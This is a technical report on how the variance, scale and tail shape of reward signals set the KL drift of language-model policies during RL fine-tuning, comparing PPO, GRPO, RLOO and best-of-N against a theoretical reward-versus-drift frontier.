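# How the variance and sharpness of a reward signal drive policy drift in RL fine-tuning

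## Rewards, policies and the measurement of drift

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to write from a large body of text, and has usually learned from worked examples how to follow instructions. In RL fine-tuning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the method to make assistants more helpful and less harmful, and to improve models' performance in mathematics and programming.

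Every such change moves the model away from where it started. Some movement is intended, but too much is risky because the score only stands in for what the developers want. After enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. How far the model moves depends partly on settings that engineers choose, such as the learning rate. It also depends, less visibly, on how widely the scores differ among the answers the model would give to the same prompt.

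### The training loop

In RL, the model is called a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The answer's score is called the *reward*. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is much simpler than classical RL, where an agent's action changes the situation it meets next. In RL fine-tuning, one prompt and one answer make a complete episode, and the model usually receives one reward for the whole answer.

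A round of training begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples one or more answers to each, and the scoring procedure rates them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each reward, often the average reward for that prompt. What remains is the *advantage*: how much better or worse this answer did than expected. Finally the algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

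where $r$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $b$ is the baseline and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. The advantage decides whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how hard to push. Then the changed policy writes new answers, and the loop runs again, often for thousands of batches.

A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take one prompt with only four possible answers, each of which the starting model gives with probability 1/4, and two rewards that could score them:

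| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | | |
| Wide reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Narrow reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0125 |

With the mean as baseline, the wide reward gives advantages of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the update makes A and B less likely and C and D more likely. The narrow reward ranks the answers identically, but every advantage is a tenth as large. The two rewards are equally good as rankings, but that doesn't determine whether they take the policy to the same place or at the same speed.

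### Where the rewards come from

Developers almost never have a numerical measure of an answer's true quality, so they train on a *proxy reward*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual proxies into three types: learned reward models, rule-based rewards and language models acting as judges. In experiments, researchers often use a separate score, the *gold reward*, to stand for true quality and hold it out of training.

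A learned reward model starts from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to give the winners higher scores. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace back to the matching of players in games:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

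Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, averaged over the comparisons. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. The size of the differences does matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wide reward implies that people would choose D over A about 95% of the time, while the narrow reward implies 57%.

Rule-based rewards need no training. A program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and gives 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Some developers add a term for correct formatting so that the program can find the answer. If the policy succeeds a fraction $p$ of the time, the variance of a plain 0/1 reward is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the policy solves the problem half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. When a rule is hard to write,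 as for checking whether a proof holds, developers can use a judge model. They give it the question, the criteria and perhaps the right answer, then turn its written verdict into a number.

### The price of moving, and how to measure it

Many training runs charge the policy for leaving its starting point. The algorithm then maximizes expected reward minus β times a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

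averaged over prompts. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the moment RL began. The coefficient β works as an exchange rate, the amount of reward that one unit of KL costs, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. The penalty is far from universal. Ackermann and colleagues name two recent open model families, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, whose developers left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards, and Lambert reports that many pipelines for reasoning models switch it off entirely. The policy drifts in those runs too; the objective simply puts no price on it.

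KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence compares two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is an average over answers sampled from the trained policy. Each answer contributes the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference. The result is in nats, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then the KL is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

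The order of the two distributions matters: swapping them in this example gives 0.511 nats, which is one reason Lambert calls the common phrase "KL distance" colloquial. The penalty usually uses the "reverse" KL, which puts the trained policy first. This KL is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference hardly ever gave, but abandoning an old answer raises it comparatively little. If training had driven the second answer's probability to zero, the reverse KL would be only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the other order would give infinity.

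A real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so training code estimates the KL from the answers it has already sampled, by subtracting the reference's log-probability from the policy's. Single samples are noisy. In the two-answer case, one answer contributes 0.59 and the other −1.61, while the average weighted by the policy's probabilities is 0.368. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared this plain estimator with a popular lower-noise alternative, placing each either inside the reward or directly in the training loss. Both estimators give the correct KL on average, but only the plain one, placed in the reward, gave an unbiased *gradient* of it, so the penalty can be wrong even when the logged drift is correct.

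Some papers also report KL per token and others per answer. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the KL per answer is the expected value of that sum. An average of 0.01 nats per token over a 500-token answer makes 5 nats per answer. A "KL of 0.01" given without a unit can therefore mean very different amounts of drift, and a policy that learns to write longer answers can drift further per answer while its per-token average stays the same. The two quantities also have different gradients. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the gradient of the per-answer KL contains the per-token gradients plus another term, because an early token changes the text that all later tokens continue. In this report, *policy drift* means the KL of the trained policy from the reference, in nats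 per answer unless another unit is given.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Most experiments on drift use one of three algorithms, which differ mainly in how they compute advantages and where they apply the KL penalty.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. In language-model training, the actions are tokens, and a second network, the value model, provides the baseline by predicting future reward.

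REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops the value model and treats the whole answer as one action. It samples several answers to a prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. For example, if the policy samples A, B, C and D once each under the wide reward, D's baseline is 1 and its advantage is 2. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to learning from human preferences, with the KL penalty folded into the reward.

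*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a mathematical model, sampling a group of 64 answers per question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a form of whitening. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio, needs no value model, and puts the KL penalty in the loss.

PPO's band limits how far each round moves the policy from the *old policy*, the one that sampled the current batch. It doesn't limit total drift from the reference, because the algorithm replaces the old policy every round while the reference stays fixed. Schulman and colleagues measured a KL of about 0.02 for the first update on a simulated hopping robot, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch in their language-model runs, but both numbers describe single rounds. Small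 steps in a consistent direction add up quickly because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance between nearby policies. A hundred updates of 0.0001 nats each, all in the same direction, end about 1 nat from the start, whereas adding their KLs would give only 0.01. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, lists movement from the old policy and drift from the reference as separate metrics, with a note that they are not the same.

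### Scale, margin, variance, sharpness and tails

The *reward scale* is a constant that multiplies every reward. The narrow reward is the wide reward at a scale of 0.1. A *margin* is the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Under the wide reward, for example, the margin between A and D is 3. Changing the scale multiplies all margins by the same factor, but margins can also differ from prompt to prompt at a fixed scale.

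*Reward variance* summarizes the margins for one prompt in a single number. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the average squared distance of the reward from its mean, over answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared margin between two independently sampled answers. For the wide reward, the average squared margin is 2.5, so the variance is 1.25, as shown in the table. Multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so shrinking rewards to a tenth of their size reduces the variance to a hundredth. Razin and colleagues contrast variance with accuracy, the usual benchmark for reward models, which counts how many pairs a model ranks correctly, regardless of the margin. The wide and narrow rewards have the same accuracy.

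Reward variance depends on both the reward function and the policy. If the policy shifts until it gives D 97% of the time and each other answer 1%, the variance of the wide reward falls from 1.25 to about 0.14, even though the scores are still 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Ackermann and colleagues use *sharpness* in two senses. The first applies to answers: a reward is sharp where two very similar answers get very different scores. A margin of 1 between C and D is suspicious if they are the same solution with a different closing line, but unremarkable if they are different solutions. This sense requires a measure of similarity between texts, which Ackermann and colleagues concede is difficult to define for language models. The second sense applies to the model's weights: a maximum of the expected reward is sharp if a small change to the weights makes the expected reward fall steeply, and flat if it barely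 falls.

*Tail weight* concerns the rare extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every $t > 0$. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues apply the term when the values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well. Variance is a poor guide to extremes. A reward that gives 100 to one answer in 10,000 and 0 to the rest has a variance of about 1, slightly below that of the wide reward, but the high-scoring answer would appear in fewer than one in 150 groups of 64 samples.

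### Gradient noise and disagreement between reward models

In most of the RL literature, "variance" means the variance of gradient estimates, which Razin and colleagues warn against confusing with reward variance. Gradient variance is sampling noise, the difference in the computed update between one set of answers and another drawn from the same policy. Going from 4 sampled answers to 64 cuts the variance of the averaged update to about a sixteenth but leaves the wide reward's variance at 1.25. A baseline can also reduce the noise without changing the expected update. Ahmadian and colleagues are referring to this noise when they argue that variance is less of a worry in fine-tuning than in classical RL. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the PPO setting with unbiased but the noisiest gradient estimates reached the highest reward. This result is not evidence for or against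 rewards with a wide or narrow spread.

Disagreement between reward models is different from reward variance. Three reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starts will score a given answer somewhat differently. This spread reflects uncertainty about the learned reward, and Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses a simple statistical model to illustrate how such uncertainty grows where comparison data is sparse. Reward variance measures how much a single model's scores vary across answers. If three models all give four answers the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the same order, they agree completely, and each has a reward variance of 1.25. If they assigned the same scores in different orders, they would disagree, but each variance would still be 1.25.

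## How reward variance sets the distance the policy travels

The wide and narrow rewards rank the four answers in the same order, but once the objective includes a KL penalty, they have different optimal policies. A few lines of algebra give the optimal policy for each reward exactly. Real runs often stop short of this optimum, and how fast they approach it is a separate question, but it still shows how reward scale, variance and β trade off against one another.

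### The tilted optimum

Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation. The policy has to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the standard solution, which uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

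$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Everything here except the reward and the log-ratio is the same for all answers, so $\ln \pi(y)$ must equal $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating and normalizing,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

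Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. An answer that the reference never gives still has probability zero, however high its reward.

Tilting multiplies the ratio of any two answers' probabilities by $e^{\text{margin}/\beta}$, so a margin equal to β multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 2.7. Under the wide reward with β = 1, D starts out as likely as A and ends up about 20 times as likely.

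The optimum $\pi^*$ is unique. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves that any other policy $\pi$ scores lower on the penalized objective by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is zero only when the two policies are identical. The same lemma will help show below how far PPO and GRPO fall short of the optimum.

### Reward scale is the inverse of β

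The reward and β enter the optimum only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward by $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing β by $c$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Whether a prompt's answers all score 9 or all score 1, the optimum for that prompt is the reference policy.

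So a reader can't tell from β = 0.05 alone how tightly the penalty holds the policy. The wide reward at β = 1 and the narrow reward at β = 0.1 lead to exactly the same policy, 0.44 nats from the reference, while the narrow reward at β = 1 leads to one only 0.006 nats away.

Sampling can also change the reward's scale unintentionally. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines "enrichment", in which training draws samples from a modified version of the policy that finds rewarded answers more often. If rewarded answers turn up α times as often and the code does not correct for it, the reward term of the objective is multiplied by α while the KL term stays the same, so the penalty's relative strength falls to 1/α. In a simulation with α between 1/16 and 64, every α above 1 made the intended objective peak at around step 70 and then fall, while the distorted objective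 kept rising. With α below 1, neither objective fell, but training levelled off at a much lower reward.

Without a KL penalty, the scale of the reward doesn't affect where the policy ends up. The optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, which is D under both the wide and narrow rewards. Both runs would move toward that policy, ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats from the start, but at different speeds.

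### From variance to KL

Since $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \ln Z$, the drift of the optimum is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} - \ln Z.$$

The variance appears when this is written with the *cumulant generating function*, a compact summary of a distribution's shape. Let μ be the mean reward under the reference and $t = 1/\beta$. Then

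$$K(t) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}t^2 + \frac{\kappa_3}{6}t^3 + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}t^4 + \dots$$

Here σ² is the reward variance under the reference. The higher *cumulants* describe the rest of the shape: $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and $\kappa_4$ how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution of the same variance. The derivative $K'(t)$ equals the reward gain, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mu$. Substituting into the formula for the drift gives

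$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = tK'(t) - K(t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2} + \frac{\kappa_3}{3\beta^3} + \frac{\kappa_4}{8\beta^4} + \dots$$

When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the first term dominates and

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2}.$$

Doubling the reward scale therefore roughly quadruples the drift, and so does halving β.

For normally distributed rewards, every cumulant after the second is zero and the formula is exact. Tilting shifts the whole reward distribution upward by σ²/β without changing its width. With σ = 1, setting β = 0.5 gives 2 nats of drift and a reward gain of 2, while β = 0.1 gives 50 nats and a gain of 10. The second case shouldn't be taken literally, because a normal distribution produces a value at least ten standard deviations above its mean only about once in 10²³ draws, and nobody has checked that a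 reward model's scores stay normal that far from the mean. But it does show how quickly a modest-looking cut in β can remove any effective limit on drift.

Gain and drift are tied together in the Gaussian case. Eliminating β from the two expressions leaves

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} = \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

so each further unit of reward costs more drift than the last.

### Where the approximation fails

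The wide reward is far from Gaussian, with just four equally likely values. The exact results are easy to compute:

| β | Final probability of D | Reward gain | Exact KL (nats) | Var/(2β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 62.5 |

The approximation is decent at β = 2 but very inaccurate by β = 0.1. By then the policy has put almost all its probability on D, and the KL can't grow past ln 4, the value it reaches when D has all the probability.

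The approximation ignores the way reward variance changes as the policy moves. An exact version takes it into account:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \int_0^{1/\beta} s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(r)\,ds,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_s(r)$ is the variance under the policy tilted with coefficient $1/s$. If the variance stayed at σ² throughout, the integral would come to σ²/(2β²). Under the wide reward it shrinks from 1.25 at the start to 1.02 at β = 2 and 0.62 at β = 1, as the policy crowds onto D.

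The wide reward is symmetric, so its third cumulant $\kappa_3$ is 0, but its tails are much lighter than a normal distribution's, and its fourth cumulant $\kappa_4$ is −2.125. At β = 2, the $\kappa_4$ term lowers the estimate by 0.017 nats, which brings it close to the exact value. At β = 1, it lowers the estimate by 0.27 nats, which is too much, and the series needs several more terms to become accurate.

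Anyone who wants a guarantee instead of an approximation can use a lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the rewards span a range of at most $b\beta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{e^b - 1 - b}{b^2} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)}{\beta^2}.$$

The variance here is measured after tilting. As the range shrinks, the first fraction approaches 1/2, which recovers the familiar formula. For the wide reward at β = 1, the bound is 1.10 nats, well above the actual value of 0.44.

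### Right-or-wrong rewards

A 0/1 reward moves probability from wrong answers to right ones and leaves the proportions within each group alone. If the reference solves a problem a fraction $p$ of the time, the optimum solves it a fraction

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

and the KL depends only on $p$ and $p'$. The most the policy can do is succeed every time, so the drift of the optimum cannot exceed ln(1/p). That ceiling is 0.69 nats for a problem the reference solves half the time, and 4.6 nats for one it solves once in a hundred tries.

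| β | p = 0.5: exact KL | p = 0.5: Var/(2β²) | p = 0.01: exact KL | p = 0.01: Var/(2β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.0097 | 0.0050 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 12.5 | 4.56 | 0.50 |

The even-odds problem has 25 times the reward variance of the hard one, and at β = 1 it drifts about eleven times as far. At β = 0.3 the two drift almost equally, and at β = 0.1 the hard problem drifts more than six times as far. Tilting initially raises the variance on the hard problem because the success rate moves toward one half, where variance is highest. Starting variance is therefore a good guide to drift only while the penalty is strong (large β). When the penalty is weaker, drift depends more on how rare correct answers are at the start.

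Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method on the same variance. They want to know which problems a model can learn most from, and measure this by the KL of the reference from the optimum, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. That is the opposite order from policy drift. They show that it equals $K(1/\beta)$, which is right, and that for Gaussian rewards it equals σ²/(2β²), the same as the drift. For 0/1 rewards they state a lower bound:

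$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

This lower bound doesn't hold as stated, because the proof assumes that 1/β is very small and drops the higher-order terms. With a success rate p = 1/2 and β = 1, the true value is 0.120 and the bound is 0.125. With β = 0.1, they are 4.3 and 12.5. If the success rate is at least one half but below 1, the bound exceeds the true value at every β, because tilting toward success can then only shrink the variance. It is better read as an approximation for large β.

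Even with this correction, the practical advice to train on problems of intermediate difficulty still holds. Problems that the model always or never solves lie at zero distance from the optimum, so the model can't learn from them. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and kept only problems that it currently solved between 30% and 70% of the time. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks was 30.1%, compared with 26.3% without the filter. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.8% with the filter and 39.6% without it. These experiments measured accuracy, not KL, so they support the filter more than the formula behind it.

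### One β, many prompts

A training run normally uses a single β for every prompt, but reward variance differs between prompts. If rewards are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy is 0.5 nats from the reference on the first prompt and 8 nats away on the second.

Averaging drift across prompts hides this difference. If 90% of prompts are of the first kind, the mean drift is a moderate-sounding 1.25 nats, but the other 10% account for 64% of it.

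Uneven drift across prompts is not necessarily a defect. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also considers replacing the KL penalty with a fixed KL budget, averaged over prompts. The solution is again a tilted policy, with one coefficient shared by all prompts and chosen so that the policy uses exactly the whole budget. So if a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt, it is efficient for the policy to drift most where answers differ most in reward. This becomes a problem when a prompt has a large spread only because the reward model stretches its scores there, since the policy drifts just as far.

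If every reward doubles under a fixed KL budget, the coefficient β doubles too, and the policy stays the same. Reward scale therefore affects how far the policy moves only when the engineer fixes β and lets the KL vary.

### How much reward a nat can buy

The square-root relation found for Gaussian rewards is also a ceiling for a much larger class of rewards. It applies to every policy, tilted or not, however someone trained it. Mroueh's condition is that the rewards under the reference are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that some constant $s^2$ satisfies $K(t) \le s^2t^2/2$ for all $t$, positive or negative. Then

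$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] \;\le\; \sqrt{2 s^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for a model with Gaussian rewards, and the same steps work here. They start from a standard inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^f].$$

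Setting $f = t(r - \mu)$ and dividing by $t$ shows that the gain is at most $\mathrm{KL}/t + ts^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/s$, where it equals the ceiling, $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

The result also sets a minimum drift for any given gain in average reward. If $s$ equals the standard deviation, as it does for Gaussian rewards, raising the average reward by one standard deviation requires at least half a nat of drift. Two standard deviations require at least 2 nats, and three require at least 4.5. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can avoid this limit. Larger gains for the same drift are possible only if the reward has fatter tails, which cause other problems.

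The constant $s^2$ is not always the variance, and substituting the variance can make the ceiling on reward gain too low. For the problem that the reference solves once in a hundred tries, a policy that always solves it gains 0.99 in reward at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Using the variance, 0.0099, would put the ceiling at 0.30, less than a third of that gain. When successes are rare, a policy can therefore have much reward to gain even though the variance is small. For a 0/1 reward, $s^2 = 1/4$ is always safe, and here it gives a ceiling of 1.52.

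Experiments had suggested the square-root relationship before the theory explained it. Aouad and colleagues credit the observation to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found in 2023 that reward rose roughly with the square root of KL until errors in the proxy began to offset the gains.

### An exact formula, and a claim to have refuted the square root

A ceiling leaves open how much reward a policy can actually get. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, answer that with an identity. They average the log-ratio of the two policies under each policy in turn:

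$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} - \ln Z, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) = \ln Z - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

Adding these makes $\ln Z$ disappear, so

$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, a symmetric version of KL. For the wide reward at β = 1, the two parts are 0.439 and 0.554, which add up to 0.993, the gain in the earlier table. The identity holds whatever the shape of the reward distribution.

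Nobody has the optimal policy to measure, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain as a covariance, under the reference, between the reward and the tilting factor $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. This can be estimated using only the model *before* training. The method is to sample many answers to a prompt, score them, and weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted average reward minus the plain average estimates the gain. The weighted average reward divided by $\beta$, minus the logarithm of the mean weight, estimates the KL. Repeating the calculation on the same samples for many values of $\beta$ traces the *frontier*, the highest reward gain available at each level of drift.

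With Gaussian rewards, the identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees with the square-root scaling, so their claim that it "disproves" that scaling goes too far. Both KLs equal σ²/(2β²), so the Jeffreys divergence is σ²/β² and the identity gives a gain of σ²/β, which is exactly $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The two formulas look different only because the new one contains β, which changes along the frontier. The tilted policy therefore achieves the older bound at every β, although they describe it as a bound that no policy can achieve. The identity does refute the idea that gain follows a square root at every KL for every reward distribution, and it gives the true curve when the distribution isn't Gaussian.

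Even for the four-answer example, the square-root formula estimates the gain well from the actual KL. At β = 1 it predicts a gain of 1.05, and the true gain is 0.99. At β = 0.5 it predicts 1.53, and the true gain is 1.34. The formula Var/(2β²) overestimates the KL by more than 40% at β = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.5. Both the gain and the KL fall short of their Gaussian values as the policy runs out of better answers, and much of the error cancels when the gain is computed from the KL. An engineer who can measure a run's KL therefore has a fairly robust estimate of the largest reward gain possible at that KL, but predicting the KL from β and the variance is much less reliable.

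### PPO, GRPO and best-of-N against the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the frontier to evaluate PPO, GRPO and *best-of-N* sampling. Best-of-N involves no training. It samples N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. For the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model answered BeaverTails prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful replies. For the summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For the frontier, they took 10,000 samples per prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10. They ran PPO and GRPO with 13 to 15 hyperparameter settings each per task.

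The highest reward gains within the range of KL that the frontier covered were:

| | Frontier | Best-of-N | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (BeaverTails) | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summarization (TL;DR) | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N reached 98% or more of the frontier's maximum on both tasks. GRPO reached 77% on safety and 73% on summarization, while PPO reached 75% on safety and 55% on summarization. PPO's summarization figure comes from a noisy run and drops to 0.187, or 48%, without the two noisiest runs.

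The near-tie at the top is weaker evidence than it looks. Reweighting 10,000 samples cannot produce a KL above ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, and the safety frontier stops at 9.14. At that end the estimate puts almost all the weight on the single best sample, which is also the sample best-of-N picks when N is 10,000. The evidence lower down the curve is stronger, because best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier at every N, while PPO and GRPO were clearly below it at every KL tested.

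The lemma about shortfalls helps interpret that gap. If a trained policy has the same KL as a point on the frontier, the penalties cancel and the missing reward equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where β is the penalty coefficient at that point. For example, with Gaussian rewards and σ = 1, the frontier policy at 2 nats of drift has a reward gain of 2 and β = 0.5. A trained policy that gained only 1.5 with the same drift would be 1 nat away from the optimal one, and part of its drift would have added no reward.

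A badly chosen β can't explain this, since changing β only moves the optimum along the frontier. In the safety experiments, GRPO's best gain stayed between 1.89 and 2.12 while β ranged from 0.003 to 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect a structural limit in current RL methods, but their experiments don't isolate a cause. One possible cause is that all prompts share the same weights, so training can't tilt each prompt's answers independently. Another is that common implementations compute biased KL gradients. A third is that GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, which slightly changes its optimum.

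### Choosing by rank

Best-of-N has no β, and it uses the rewards only to see which answer comes first. Multiplying every score by a thousand, or squeezing the scores together without changing their order, has no effect on which answer wins. N alone limits how far it moves from the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference policy is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. Mroueh proves this bound from the statistics of ranked samples. A random answer from the reference policy is equally likely to fall at any percentile $u$ of the reference's rewards, while the best of N falls there with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL between these two percentile distributions is exactly $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, and converting percentiles back into answers cannot increase it. Ties in reward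 make the true KL smaller.

In the four-answer example, best-of-4 picks D 68% of the time and drifts 0.59 nats. Under the wide scoring, it gains 1.12 in reward, and the frontier at that drift is 1.13. Under the narrow scoring, best-of-4 gives the same policy and drift, whereas a penalized policy with β fixed at 1 would drift a hundredth as far.

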